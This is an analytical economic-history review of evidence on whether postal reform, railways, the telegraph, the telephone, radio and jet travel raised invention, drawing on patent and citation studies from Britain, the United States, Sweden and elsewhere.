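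*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2022) uses this staggered rollout to compare cities with reformed and unreformed post offices. Delivery errors fell by 11% in the reformed cities. Clerks on the mail trains recorded these errors, so the local offices could not hide them. Staff turnover fell by 18%, and each carrier handled more mail. More spending may explain part of the improvement, because the number of postal workers rose by 14%, but errors per worker also fell.

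Patents then increased in the reformed cities relative to the others. The number of inventors per patent did not change, since nearly every patent had only one. Inventors became 2.8 percentage points more likely to assign their patents to a business, compared with a sample average of 1.4%. When both cities in a pair had reformed post offices, the chance that people from the two cities shared a patent in a given year was 3.2 percentage points higher. A better post seems to have helped inventors deal with companies and partners in other places.

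Larger cities got the reform first, and their patents may have been going to grow faster anyway. Aneja and Xu found no strong sign of this in the years before the reform. Patents still rose when they repeated the comparison with cities of similar population and postal staff, although they could find a match for only 38% of the reformed cities.

This result comes from a working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed, and the study has since changed its emphasis. The 2022 version is subtitled "Postal Reform and Innovation during the Gilded Age". *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024), the version in the *American Economic Review*, is instead subtitled "Civil Service Reform and Public Sector Performance". The evidence for better mail is therefore stronger than the evidence for more invention.

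### What happened when the railway arrived

Railways carried letters, but also inventors, customers and coal. The largest measured effect comes from the United States. In *Dense Enough To Be Brilliant*, Perlman (2016) mapped about 700,000 patents to counties and compared them with the spread of canals and railways up to 1900. Patents per person doubled in the twenty years after a railway reached a county. In counties that already had patents before the railway came, the rate was fairly steady and began to climb only after the line arrived. If railway companies had simply chosen counties where invention was taking off, the climb would probably have started earlier.

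The doubling happened mostly in counties that had few patents to begin with. If counties with a tenth of a country's patents double their output, the national total rises by only a tenth. Perlman estimates that better transport explains about 8% of the growth in American patenting over the century. The large mid-century surge in patenting began in the most developed places, which already had good connections. When she leaves out counties that were already well served in 1850, the estimate doubles.

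The share also depends heavily on how she accounts for the choice of routes. When she follows the same counties over time from 1840 to 1870, she attributes just 2% of the growth in patenting to transport. In a second method, she draws straight lines from 14 large ports to the biggest inland settlements of 1830. A county that happened to lie on several of these lines was likely to get a railway early, whatever its own prospects. Using only the differences in transport that these lines predict, she attributes about 20% of the growth to transport. But the margin of error is so wide that she cannot rule out that both methods measure the same effect.

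The economists Andersson, Berger and Prawitz compared Swedish municipalities as the railway network spread and found that a connection raised patenting, because more people became inventors and each inventor produced more. Inventors along the lines also began to work on ideas that were useful outside their own district and to sell the patents to firms elsewhere on the network. In a separate study, Berger and Prawitz found that inventors with access to the railway were more likely to patent jointly, including with people who lived far away.

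Martinez, Nuvolari and Vasta found less encouraging results in Italy, where railways increased patenting only after more than two decades and most of the extra patents were of low quality. Counting every patent equally would exaggerate such a gain in innovation.

### Information, markets or new towns

The railway results have at least two possible explanations besides information moving faster. A railway lets an inventor sell to more people, which makes an invention worth more even if its maker has learned nothing new. It also creates towns, where lawyers, banks and patent agents make it easier to turn an idea into a patent.

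Perlman tested these explanations against each other. She measured each county's access to markets by adding up the population of the counties it could trade with, giving less weight to those where shipping a ton of goods cost more. A new line in Ohio could improve a New York county's access without new track in New York. Market access had little reliable connection with patenting. Transport inside the county mattered much more. She measured it as the share of the county's land within 1.5, 5 or 15 miles of a railway, canal, navigable river or port, and the shorter distances were more closely related to patenting.

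To test whether railways spread information, she listed terms for new technologies and measured the time between each term's first use in any American patent and its first use in a patent from a given county. She found little evidence that new terms reached a county sooner once it had better transport. There was good reason to expect that they would, because until 1871 anyone who wanted to read a patent in full had to travel to Washington or pay a substantial fee for a copy, and most inventors relied on magazines such as *Scientific American*.

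In a sample of newly connected counties, the first new patents were for local industries, such as machines for handling cotton or grain. Inventors then patented railway couplers and, in the north, ways to clear snow from the track. As towns grew, inventors moved on to medicines and furniture. Perlman concludes that railways raised patenting mainly because towns formed around them and made patents cheaper to obtain. If so, part of the doubling came from more people patenting their ideas, without an equal rise in the number of ideas. However, her word test can detect news only when a local inventor later used the new term in a patent, so it would miss a conversation on a train that solved an old problem.

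The Swedish results fit better with the idea that communication mattered. Joint patents between distant inventors suggest that travel helped people work together, and a rise in the value of local patents would not explain them. But the railway also made it possible to sell patents along the line, which is a market effect. Because the trains carried people, goods and post at once, we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing connected with unconnected places.

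The effects of cheaper letters and better transport are easier to separate with the Penny Post. Postage fell everywhere on the same day, while the cost of moving people and goods changed gradually as new lines opened. Hanlon and colleagues calculated travel costs between towns for every year, using a combined network of coastal routes, canals, roads and railways. They then held each town's access to markets constant when they estimated the effect of cheaper letters. The old postage also rose in steps with distance, so they could compare towns that were almost equally far away but faced different charges. The American postal reform also changed the mail without adding railway lines, but its effect is harder to interpret. Aneja and Xu suggest that larger markets, a stronger local economy and the spread of knowledge may explain the rise in patents, but they do not measure how much each contributed.

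Even in Britain, cheap letters carried orders and invoices as well as technical advice. A manufacturer in Leeds could now ask about an invention in Bristol for a penny, which made that invention easier to sell. The citation results are the best sign that scientific knowledge spread too, since scientists don't cite colleagues to reach customers. For patents, the Penny Post study isolates the effect of cheaper letters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ideas in them from the effect of easier sales.

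### How long the response took

People started using the new services almost at once. The number of British letters doubled within a year of the reform. Invention took longer to respond, but the exact delay is unclear because the Penny Post study compares two whole decades, so an effect that began in 1841 would look the same as one that began in 1846. If the study's patent result is right, some response arrived within ten years.

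The American postal study follows cities each year for up to ten years after the reform. The gap in delivery errors widened for about five years and then stayed large. The gap in patents grew more slowly. The effects of railways took longer still. The American doubling was spread over twenty years, and the Italian effect appeared only after that.

A test for a sudden break in patents on the day a line opened or a price fell would therefore probably find nothing, even if the technology had a real effect. Five years without a response would also be weak evidence against an effect. For a change in the mail, a decade seems a reasonable time to wait before concluding that inventors did not respond. The railway lags are a less certain guide to other channels, because part of the delay was probably the time towns took to grow around the stations. A telegraph line, by contrast, could carry news of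 an invention as soon as it opened.

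## The telegraph, 1844 to 1914

Samuel Morse and his associates opened the first American telegraph line on 24 May 1844, covering the roughly 40 miles between Washington and Baltimore. By 1850, private companies were operating about 12,000 miles of line in the United States, enough to connect most of the major cities. The historian Bruce Hunt, in *To Rule the Waves*, dates the first cable under the English Channel to 1851, and by the early 1870s cables reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. Unlike a railway, a telegraph line carried only messages, so it should be a cleaner test of how faster communication affects invention.

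### What people expected

The grandest predictions came in 1858, when the first Atlantic cable briefly seemed to work. The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001), adapted from Tom Standage's book *The Victorian Internet*, quotes several. The *Times* of London wrote that the cable had "half undone the Declaration of 1776" and gone far towards making the British and the Americans one people again. Another commentator thought it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" once nations could exchange their thoughts by wire. The American Civil War began less than three years later, between states that had been in telegraphic contact for a decade.

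People had more modest expectations for the telegraph on land. In 1845 a Philadelphia newspaper predicted that it would increase "the appetite for news", and the editor of the *New York Herald* thought that faster news would interest more people in public affairs. Businessmen expected enough from the telegraph to buy shares in the lines that would serve their towns, and the promoter Cyrus Field could still raise money for Atlantic cables after the first one had failed. The United States Congress seems to have expected less, since it declined to pay for extending Morse's line, which passed to private investors in 1846.

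None of these predictions is about a faster rate of invention, and none contains a number. The *Times* came closest when it wrote that nothing since Columbus compared with the "vast enlargement" the cable had given to "the sphere of human activity". That might include invention, but it is too vague to check. These few newspaper quotations show that people could be very excited about the telegraph without having invention in mind, though others may have made more precise forecasts.

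### How large the step was

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the 1858 telegraph cable advanced message speed by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the 1866 cable by 1,335 years. The only other jump of more than ten years that AI Impacts found before 1929 was Columbus's second voyage in 1493, at 1,465 years. These figures are for the fastest system that could carry a 140-character message. They are rough because AI Impacts took the speeds from various online sources without checking them thoroughly, and had too little data to look for jumps between 1493 and 1841.

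The largest of the three jumps, the 1858 cable, raised the best recorded speed by as much as two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It cannot have had much effect, because most people could not send messages any faster. The cable took more than a week to carry its first successful message, and a greeting from Queen Victoria took sixteen and a half hours. The company kept postponing the opening to the public while commercial messages piled up at both ends. According to The Globalist, the cable stopped working on 1 September, less than a month after its completion, though AI Impacts says it lasted six weeks.

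The 1866 cable lasted, and it earned £1,000 on its first day. *Return Innovation* (Coluccia and Dossi, 2023) reports that news between Britain and the United States took seven to fifteen days by steamship before the cable opened and about one day afterwards. A merchant or an inventor therefore waited roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as long for news. That is still a large change, and it is closer to what might have affected people's work than the speed of the signal in the wire.

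American land lines similarly sped up news within the country. When President William Harrison died in 1841, the news took nine days to reach St. Louis. During the 1840s, the telegraph cut the usual delay in Washington news reaching the Midwest by about a week. Newspapers began using it almost immediately. Pittsburgh was connected to Washington on 26 December 1846, and its daily papers were printing telegraphed news three days later.

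### Short messages at a high price

Most people could not use the telegraph so freely. The British Post Office took over the country's inland telegraphs in 1870 and charged a shilling for a telegram of up to twenty words. That was twelve times the price of a letter, which could hold several hundred words and a sketch. At the telegram rate, a 5,000-word scientific paper would have cost about £12 to send, compared with a few pence by post. Transatlantic telegrams cost far more.

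Customers kept their telegraph charges down by writing less. *Spinning the Web* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2018) describes the published codebooks that cotton traders used to do this. In the United States around 1850, the biggest customers were newspapers, banks and corporations. Small-town weeklies mostly copied the telegraphed news from big-city papers that came by post. The telegraph had nothing resembling a scientific journal. The economist Alexander Field notes in *Communications* that, apart from stock tickers and the news services, it mainly carried messages from one sender to one receiver.

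Some researchers found the telegraph useful. Astronomers used it to send the positions of new comets, which were only a few numbers long and had to reach other observatories before the comets moved on. But most technical knowledge was longer and less urgent, so it still went by post.

### Cotton, cloth and votes

The best-measured effect of the telegraph is on the price of cotton. Merchants in New York bought American cotton and shipped it to Liverpool. Before the transatlantic cable began working in 1866, they had to guess the current Liverpool price from news that was at least a week old. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, uses the cable's sudden success as a natural experiment, with prices and trade figures from newspapers of the time. Attempts in 1857, 1858 and 1865 had failed, so traders could not count on the next cable working and could not have adjusted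 in advance.

After the cable opened, the gap between the two prices became smaller and steadier. Exports grew, but they also became more volatile. In a summary for LSE, Steinwender explains that merchants with recent news could send more cotton when demand in Liverpool rose and less when it fell, whereas before they had shipped without knowing about either change. She estimates that the telegraph made trade more efficient by the equivalent of 8% of the value of exports. This is a large gain from information alone, and it needed no new inventions beyond the cable. It is also a level effect, because the same cable can't repeat the gain once merchants have fresh prices.

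Telegraph lines had a comparable effect on grain prices in nineteenth-century China. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices* compares places with and without access and finds that the telegraph made extreme prices rarer and less extreme. Prices reacted less to local bad weather and more to bad weather elsewhere on the network. Railways were still scarce in China, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

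Juhász and Steinwender come closer to measuring innovation, because they cover the spread of technology as well as trade. They study British cotton textile exports between 1845 and 1880. Countries that got a telegraph connection early might have been growing faster anyway, so the researchers use the shape of the sea floor to isolate the telegraph's effect. A rugged seabed made it harder to lay a working cable, and nobody could map the seabed in detail at the time, so some countries waited longer for a connection for reasons that had little to do with their demand for cloth.

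The telegraph's effect depended on how easily a buyer could describe the product in words. Merchants graded yarn by a standard number for its fineness. A handful of measurements could describe plain cloth, but printed cloth required a sample, which still had to go by ship.

| Product | Rise in imports for a 1% fall in communication time | Implied rise if a ten-day wait fell to one day |
|---|---|---|
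| Yarn | 0.27% | 86% |
| Plain cloth | 0.13% | 35% |
| Finished cloth | 0.03% (could be chance) | 7% |

The last column assumes that the same proportions hold for very large changes, which they may not. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The ranking matters for invention because a new machine is more like printed cloth than yarn, in that a buyer or rival inventor would usually want to see a drawing or model. If so, news of a machine would have arrived by telegraph long before the details of how to build it.

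Spinning technology eventually spread after the trade did. Yarn imports rose for up to ten years after a country joined the telegraph network and then began to fall, probably because the country had started spinning its own. Countries that had been connected longer had added more mechanized spinning capacity by the end of the century and had bought more spinning machines from Britain. In Bombay, between 28% and 46% of mill managers were also merchants, who could have learned about production and local demand by importing yarn. Juhász and Steinwender call part of this evidence suggestive, and their paper had not been peer reviewed.

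Even if the whole account is right, the telegraph helped mills adopt machines that British inventors had developed decades earlier. Adopting existing technology can raise a country's productivity for years without producing any new ideas. The telegraph may have led to new ideas indirectly, since more mills means more people who might improve a spinning machine, but we cannot tell from the trade figures whether it did.

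In the United States, telegraphed news also led more people to vote. Only daily newspapers could afford reports by wire, so a county's access to fresh national news depended on its distance from the nearest daily paper with a telegraph connection to Washington. Between 1840 and 1852 that distance shrank at different times in different places, often because of a new line far away. Cutting the distance by 260 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by an estimated 3.2 percentage points, or about 4.5% of average turnout. There is little evidence that this helped either party or changed how members of Congress voted.

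### The Atlantic cable and British patents

Price gaps and turnout respond to the telegraph within months, and can do so even if nobody has a new idea. To find an effect on invention, we need to compare inventors who gained more from the telegraph with those who gained less. Coluccia and Dossi look for the first group in parts of England and Wales from which many people had emigrated to the United States. They argue that these places had stronger ties to America, so the 1866 transatlantic cable should have mattered more to them.

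The economists count patents in 631 districts each year from 1860 to 1875. After 1866, patents rose more in districts with more emigrants. Because a cable to America is less useful to a town that isn't on the inland network, the economists split the districts by whether they had a telegraph station in 1862. The effect appears in the 463 connected districts but not in the other 168. The additional patents were also concentrated in the technologies in which the American counties where the emigrants settled specialized, as one would expect if some American knowledge or demand was reaching the emigrants' home districts.

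This is a direct test of whether a faster channel affected patenting, and the result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the size of the districts. Coluccia and Dossi compare numbers of patents with numbers of emigrants, and a populous district tends to have more of both. Patents in England and Wales averaged 20% more per year in 1867–1875 than in 1860–1865, according to the yearly totals in the appendix to a later version of the paper (Coluccia and Dossi, 2025). If every district's patents had risen by 20%, a district with 50 patents a year would have gained ten and a district with five would have gained one. Districts with more emigrants would therefore tend to show larger gains even if the cable had no effect.

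Comparing connected with unconnected districts doesn't remove this problem. Connected districts averaged 7.2 patents a year and unconnected ones 1.1, so a national boom would have added very few patents to the second group. The researchers found that the two groups were on the same trend before 1866, but the national total barely grew between 1860 and 1866, so this check couldn't have revealed how differently a boom would affect them. Comparing percentage growth would be a better check.

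A smaller worry is that the migration records begin in 1870, so Coluccia and Dossi use people who left between 1870 and 1875 to measure ties that existed in 1866. If the cable itself encouraged emigration, this measure would partly reflect the cable's effect. They argue that historical accounts give no sign that it did.

They interpret the extra patents mainly as a result of closer links between markets. An inventor in Lancashire whose cousin lived in Massachusetts could learn what was selling there and might patent something to meet that demand. The cable may also have carried technical ideas, but this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of market news. Like the Penny Post results, the estimate is only relative.

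A similar comparison within the United States would be harder to trust. Telegraph companies ran their wires along roads and railways and put stations in towns where they could sell enough shares. The connected towns were therefore the ones with railways and willing investors, both of which could raise patenting without the telegraph. The telegraph's effect is also hard to separate from that of cheaper letters, because the Postal Act of 1845 cut the price of a letter from Baltimore to New York from 18.75 cents to 5 a year after Morse's line opened. Shuting Li's research proposal, *Information and Innovation*, reports that counties with railways produced more patents after the Act. Li plans to add the telegraph to the comparison later.

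### The telegraph as a training ground

The telegraph also affected invention by creating demand for people who understood electricity, at a time when almost nobody else would pay for such knowledge. The Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Telegraph* (2026) describes the telegraph as the first major application of electrical science.

In the United States, many of the people who built the telegraph went on to invent other things. In *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?*, the historian Ross Thomson studied a sample of the 5,300 patents that 250 telegraph inventors received between 1836 and 1929, about 21 each. He argues that the industry's practical knowledge and networks of people were essential to later electrical inventions. He also found that 212 major electrical inventors commonly learned outside their jobs, through education and scientific societies, and increasingly did so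 over time. So the telegraph industry was an important early source of training for electrical inventors, but it became less important as universities took over that role.

The patent count alone doesn't show how much the telegraph added to invention. The United States issued about 1.7 million patents over the same period, so 5,300 is roughly 0.3% of the total. These were probably more important than the average patent, since electric light and power came out of the same field. But people this inventive might have patented plenty of things in another industry if there had been no telegraph. Thomson's evidence is stronger for the telegraph steering inventors towards electricity than for it increasing invention overall.

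Undersea cables posed harder problems than land lines, and Hunt argues that these problems shaped British physics. In 1852 the engineer Latimer Clark found that a sharp pulse sent into an undersea cable arrived late and spread out. If the operator sent dots and dashes too quickly, they ran together. The delay grew with the square of the cable's length, so a cable ten times as long had a hundred times the delay. This meant an Atlantic cable might be too slow to pay for itself.

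Michael Faraday recognized the cause as an electrical effect acting across the cable's insulation. In the 1830s he had suggested that electric and magnetic effects travel through the space around wires and charges, and most physicists had dismissed the idea. Cable companies now had a commercial reason to understand how these effects travel. Britain owned nearly all the long cables, and Hunt thinks this is why British scientists took up field theory while most of their colleagues in Germany, France and the United States did not.

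The failure of 1858 also showed how poorly engineers could measure electricity. In 1861 the physicist William Thomson and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin started a committee to set standard units, including the ohm. James Clerk Maxwell joined it the next year and helped establish the ohm's value. He later measured a related ratio of electrical units and found it close to the speed of light, which became some of the best evidence for his theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. Oliver Heaviside, who had left school at 16 to work on a North Sea cable, published the modern form of Maxwell's equations in 1885, after reaching it while studying how energy travels along a telegraph cable.

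This is a detailed account of how an industry can speed up a science, with named people working on known problems. It is less certain how much later the same physics would have arrived without cables. Faraday had the central idea before there were any cables, and Heinrich Hertz, working in Germany, first produced and detected Maxwell's waves in the late 1880s. The comparison also covers only four countries, one with a cable industry and three without, and Britain differed from the others in many other ways.

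If Hunt and Thomson are right, the telegraph's clearest contribution to invention came from a rich industry with difficult electrical problems, not from inventors sending each other telegrams. A different industry with the same problems might have done as much for physics even if it had sent no messages at all. The training effect is therefore no evidence that faster communication speeds up innovation in general. A later channel would have the same effect only if building it also forced people to work out new science.

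### Patent totals from 1840 to 1914

If all these effects were large, they might appear in national totals. The United States has numbered its patents in order since 1836, so the numbers give the total for each year. Coluccia and Dossi counted the patents for England and Wales from 1853 to 1899. The table divides both counts by the census population. The years for England and Wales are one later than the American ones because the censuses were a year apart.

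| Year (US / England and Wales) | US patents per 100,000 people | England and Wales patents per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 / 1841 | 3 | – |
| 1850 / 1851 | 4 | – |
| 1860 / 1861 | 14 | 16 |
| 1870 / 1871 | 32 | 16 |
| 1880 / 1881 | 26 | 22 |
| 1890 / 1891 | 40 | 37 |
| 1900 / 1901 | 32 | – |
| 1910 / 1911 | 38 | – |

The American patenting rate rose about eightfold between 1850 and 1870, just after the telegraph network had spread across the country. It then changed much less, and was still only about 40 in 1914. This looks like a temporary acceleration that left the rate permanently higher. The timing fits several other causes as well as it fits the telegraph.

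Railways spread along the same routes as the telegraph in the same decades, although Perlman estimates that better transport explains only about 8% of the century's growth in patenting. An 1861 act made patents more valuable by extending their life from 14 years to 17. More Americans were also going to school and working in manufacturing. The telegraph's share of the growth could be small even if none of these was the main cause.

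The Civil War makes it especially easy to misjudge the Atlantic cable's effect on invention. American patents fell to about 3,000 in 1861, rose to about 6,100 in 1865 and doubled to 12,300 in 1867, the year after the cable opened. The increase more likely came from inventors returning to civilian work than from the cable, which few of them could afford to use. Patents had been rising every year since 1862, and the war ended in April 1865. The number of patents hardly changed after 1867 and was still about 12,900 in 1880.

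The British series also has breaks, caused by changes in the law. A reform that took effect around 1853 made patents much cheaper, so Coluccia and Dossi warn against comparing patents before and after it. A fee cut in 1883 broke the series again, and the count rose from 6,118 patents that year to 9,809 the next. The price of a patent does not obviously distort the count in the thirty years between these changes, and the Atlantic cable was laid near the middle of that period.

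Patents grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1853 to 1866 and 3.4% a year from 1866 to 1883. This difference could easily be due to chance, because annual growth rates had a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points. A Chow test for a change in average growth in 1866 gives an F-statistic of about 1.3, below the roughly 4.2 needed for statistical significance when the date is fixed in advance.

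Patents per head in the table also did not rise between 1861 and 1871. The faster growth started after 1870, with growth of 1.0% before that year and 4.4% after it, and a search for the best date would select 1870. But F is only 3.2 for that date, which would fail the test for a single date and is much further below the higher threshold for a search.

If the change after 1870 was real, it has too many possible causes for us to credit any one of them. One is better communication, since the Post Office took over the inland telegraphs and introduced its shilling rate in 1870. Another is the boom in British industry in the early 1870s. The Elementary Education Act of 1870 is a weaker candidate, because a child who was ten when it passed would have been only 23 in 1883. Some of the growth may also be a delayed effect of the 1866 cable, because inventors took several years to respond to better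 postal services.

The British figures also don't rule out a large effect. Taken at face value, their 95% confidence interval for the change in annual growth after 1866 runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 6. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, annual growth would have had to rise by more than 5 points, enough on its own to more than double the number of patents in seventeen years. Cheap telegrams could have added half a point to annual growth throughout that time without changing the totals much.

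## Telephone, radio and jet travel, 1876 to 1970

The telegraph carried short, expensive messages between offices. The telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876, let two people talk and get immediate answers to their questions. Radio reached ships, which no wire could, and in the 1920s stations began broadcasting to mass audiences. Jet airliners entered regular service in the United States in late 1958 and made it faster to travel to meetings. Of these technologies, jets are the most useful for measuring an effect on innovation, because economists have matched flight times to patents.

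### The telephone as a local service

Bell's early publicity included playing "The Star-Spangled Banner" in Boston to 2,000 listeners in Providence, as Field describes, but companies went on to build a network for private conversations. These were mostly local at first. Ploeckl (2023), in *Market Access and Information Technology Adoption*, studied Bavaria, where the postal authority opened telephone exchanges in 306 towns between 1883 and 1905. He estimates that links to other towns led the exchange in a typical town to open about six months, or 3%, earlier and accounted for 4% of telephone lines. People in large cities mainly called others in the same city, while people in smaller places mainly called other towns.

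Most early telephone subscribers were businesses. A telephone could save a manufacturer a walk across town to a supplier, but they could already meet in person. Researchers who lived far apart gained less, because long-distance calls were expensive. When the line from New York to San Francisco opened in 1915, a three-minute call cost $20.70, well over a week's pay for most factory workers.

Ploeckl measures where people got telephones, so his results don't show whether patents rose afterwards. But a staggered rollout study could use his dates for when exchanges opened. Towns petitioned for an exchange by listing likely subscribers and their expected spending, so busy towns tended to come first, which would bias a simple comparison of patents. The government also favoured areas politically close to it, a preference that probably had less to do with invention. Having a railway station made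 no difference to how soon a town's exchange opened, so the telephone's effect should be easier to separate from the railway's than the telegraph's was.

### Why radio was not a leap in speed

*Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) concludes that radio was probably not a discontinuity in message speed. The telegraph had left very little speed to gain. Field puts transmission speed in ordinary telephone wire at 124,100 miles per second, about two thirds of the speed of light. Over the 3,500 miles between New York and London, a radio wave would arrive about a hundredth of a second sooner than a signal at that speed. Undersea telegraph cables were slower, but much of a telegram's delay came from queues, operators tapping out Morse code and messengers delivering the message. Early radio messages had the same delays.

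AI Impacts also looked for jumps in the amount of information a channel could carry, multiplied by the distance, across all technologies from 1840 to 2015. It found no jump, from the telephone or any other technology, worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In a January 2023 note, AI Impacts warned that the page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks they probably don't affect the overall conclusion.

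Radio made a much larger difference to ships. A captain in mid-ocean, previously out of reach for days, could now send a distress call within minutes. Records of the fastest available message don't show this kind of change, because radio brought an existing speed to new users. Few inventors worked at sea, though, so the change probably did little to speed up innovation.

### What people expected of radio

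Some people expected radio to change the world. Guglielmo Marconi, who built the first successful wireless business, predicted in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible. The inventor Nikola Tesla told *Collier's* magazine in 1926 that it would turn the whole earth into a "huge brain". He also expected people to see and hear each other across thousands of miles with a device small enough for a waistcoat pocket. American writers of the early 1920s hoped that broadcasting would bring university lectures to remote farms and unite a scattered population.

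The First World War began two years after Marconi's prediction. Tesla's pocket device took about eighty years to arrive. Many American colleges opened radio stations in the 1920s, but most had given them up by the mid-1930s, and stations paid for by advertising came to dominate.

None of these predictions includes a rate of invention. Tesla's comes closest, because his "huge brain" of connected people resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but he did not estimate how much more it would discover.

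### Broadcasting and exchange between researchers

Even very good data on broadcasting would only weakly test whether communication between researchers speeds up invention. A broadcast goes from one transmitter to many receivers, so a listener with half of a solution cannot reply. Commercial stations also chose programmes that would attract an audience for advertisers, and technical problems rarely attracted one.

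A rise in patents in counties that got a radio station early would not show that researchers had exchanged more ideas. Listeners might have heard about new products, or children who enjoyed science programmes might have become engineers twenty years later. If patents did not rise, a two-way channel might still have helped researchers. Amateur radio operators would be a better group to study, since they could transmit as well as receive and many built their own equipment.

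The telephone industry also affected invention by paying for research. Profits from the American telephone monopoly supported Bell Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for something better than the vacuum tubes that amplified calls. Undersea cables had advanced British physics in a similar way.

### Jets and patent citations

In 1951, the fastest scheduled trip from New York to Los Angeles took 10 hours 20 minutes, with a stop in Chicago. By 1956, propeller aircraft could fly the route non-stop in 8 hours 30 minutes, and in 1961 the Boeing 707 jet took 5 hours 15 minutes. The trip from New York to Boston shortened by only 13 minutes between 1951 and 1966.

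Pauly and Stipanicic (2024), in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, used the timetables of six airlines to find the fastest trips between 108 metropolitan areas. Travel times fell by an average of 29% from 1951 to 1966, and by 41% between places more than 2,000 km (about 1,240 miles) apart.

Unlike railways, the new aircraft had little direct effect on the movement of goods. Planes carried less than 0.1% of American freight in 1964, measured by weight and distance. More than 60% of the flights in a 1957 government survey were for business (Pauly and Stipanicic, 2024, appendix). A federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled routes and fares, which limited airlines' freedom to add routes to fast-growing cities. About 90% of the fall in travel time came from faster aircraft and 10% from changes in routes.

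To find out whether knowledge travelled further, Pauly and Stipanicic counted citations between corporate patents filed from 1949 to 1968. They followed the same pairs of research sites over time and allowed for changes in the number of citations each site made or received. The table converts their estimates into the effect of halving travel time. The estimates in the last column allow for anything else that changed the effect of distance, such as cheaper long-distance calls.

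| Distance between research sites | Change in citations | Change after allowing for other effects of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 km | −1% (could be chance) | −2% (could be chance) |
| 300 to 1,000 km | +6% | +5% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 km | +7% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Over 2,000 km | +12% | +9% |

Faster flights had no clear effect on citations between places within 300 km of each other, where people could drive or take a train. The effect was largest over long distances, where flights also saved the most time. Pauly and Stipanicic calculate that shorter trips raised citations by 2.4% on average and by 6.9% between places more than 2,000 km apart, which is about a third of the actual increase at that distance. A more recent abstract of *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* gives that share as 30%.

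The 6.9% is probably too low, because it comes from multiplying the estimated effect of a 1% change by 41, which is accurate only for small changes. For a 41% cut, the exact formula gives about 9%, which is over two fifths of the increase.

The result for long distances also holds when the researchers replace actual travel times with the times an average aircraft of each year would have taken on the 1951 routes. This removes any bias from airlines putting jets on routes between cities that were already exchanging more ideas. Controlling for telephones barely changes the result, but the control is crude because it uses the share of households with a telephone in 1960, which may be a poor measure of how often engineers in two cities called each other.

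### Did Americans invent more, or in different places?

Pauly and Stipanicic measured how easily inventors in each city could reach knowledge in other cities, giving more weight to cities that were a short flight away and had many patents in relevant fields. Access rose by 9% on average. They estimate that this increased patenting by 3.5% a year, about 80% of the 4.4% annual growth in their data.

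But the 4.4% is an average across combinations of cities and technologies that gives a small city as much weight as New York, which had a quarter of all patents in 1951. Nationally, patents grew by only about 1.5% a year. The estimate implies that jets raised patenting by 3.4% a year in the quarter of places that were initially most innovative, but actual growth there was 1.9%. Unless something else was sharply reducing patenting in those places, the estimate cannot be the amount that jets added to national invention.

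The researchers' method of comparison helps explain the discrepancy. Suppose jets brought Dallas closer to the main centres of chemistry than to the main centres of machinery. Pauly and Stipanicic test whether chemical patents in Dallas then grew faster than machinery patents there, after allowing for the national trend in each field. This comparison leaves out any benefit that jets gave equally to every field in Dallas, or to chemistry everywhere. It also leaves out New York's loss if companies moved chemists from there to Dallas.

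In an earlier version of the study, released in November 2021, Pauly and Stipanicic found that most of the extra patents came from new firms and from existing firms that started patenting in new places. A firm was more likely to have inventors in a city when the trip from there to its headquarters became shorter. Some of these inventors might otherwise have worked at headquarters, in which case their patents would raise the new city's total but not the country's.

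The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 5% a year. The effect falls from 3.5% to about 2.4% when the researchers account for flights making it easier to sell goods. To check whether the extra patents were trivial, they gave more weight to patents whose text introduced new concepts, and the estimated effect became larger.

There is better evidence that jet travel changed where Americans invented. The South and West's share of patents rose from 25% in 1951 to 32% in 1966, and the number of patents there grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than in the Northeast and Midwest. Pauly and Stipanicic attribute about 35% of that difference to shorter flights. Jets could have had this effect without raising the national total.

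### What meetings added to messages

American engineers in 1951 could already write, telegraph and telephone each other, yet they cited each other's patents more when jets cut five hours from a flight. This suggests that some knowledge was easier to share in person. A visitor can watch a process fail or handle a prototype, and may hear about work that nobody has written down. Jets also carried mail, but saving a few hours in the air would make little difference to a letter that took a day or more to deliver.

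The data cover flight times, not meetings. Many travellers were probably selling products, and a company may cite a patent because it has met the owner as a customer or competitor. People who meet may also start writing and calling each other, so part of the gain from jets could have come through those letters and calls.

At distances of more than 2,000 km, halving the travel time raised citations by about 12%. The size of this effect suggests that meetings were useful but not essential. Much of the exchange between distant inventors was already happening when the trip took a whole day. The jet study measures what shorter trips added for people who already had telephones and cheap post, so it does not show that better ways of sending messages are useless.

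### Communication and the fast growth of 1920 to 1970

These technologies spread during the fastest sustained productivity growth in American history. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920 and 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, before slowing again.

Gordon attributes much of this to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed factories, farms and homes over several decades. Chemists developed cheap fertilizer, plastics and new drugs. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to half in 1940. Industrial laboratories employed roughly ten times as many scientists and engineers in 1940 as in 1921.

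The timing doesn't fit well with communication as the main cause of the fast growth. Jets arrived when that growth was nearly over. The share of American households with a telephone fell from about 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933 and did not recover until the 1940s, yet the economist Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. Household figures are only a rough guide, though, because laboratories and large companies mostly kept their telephones.

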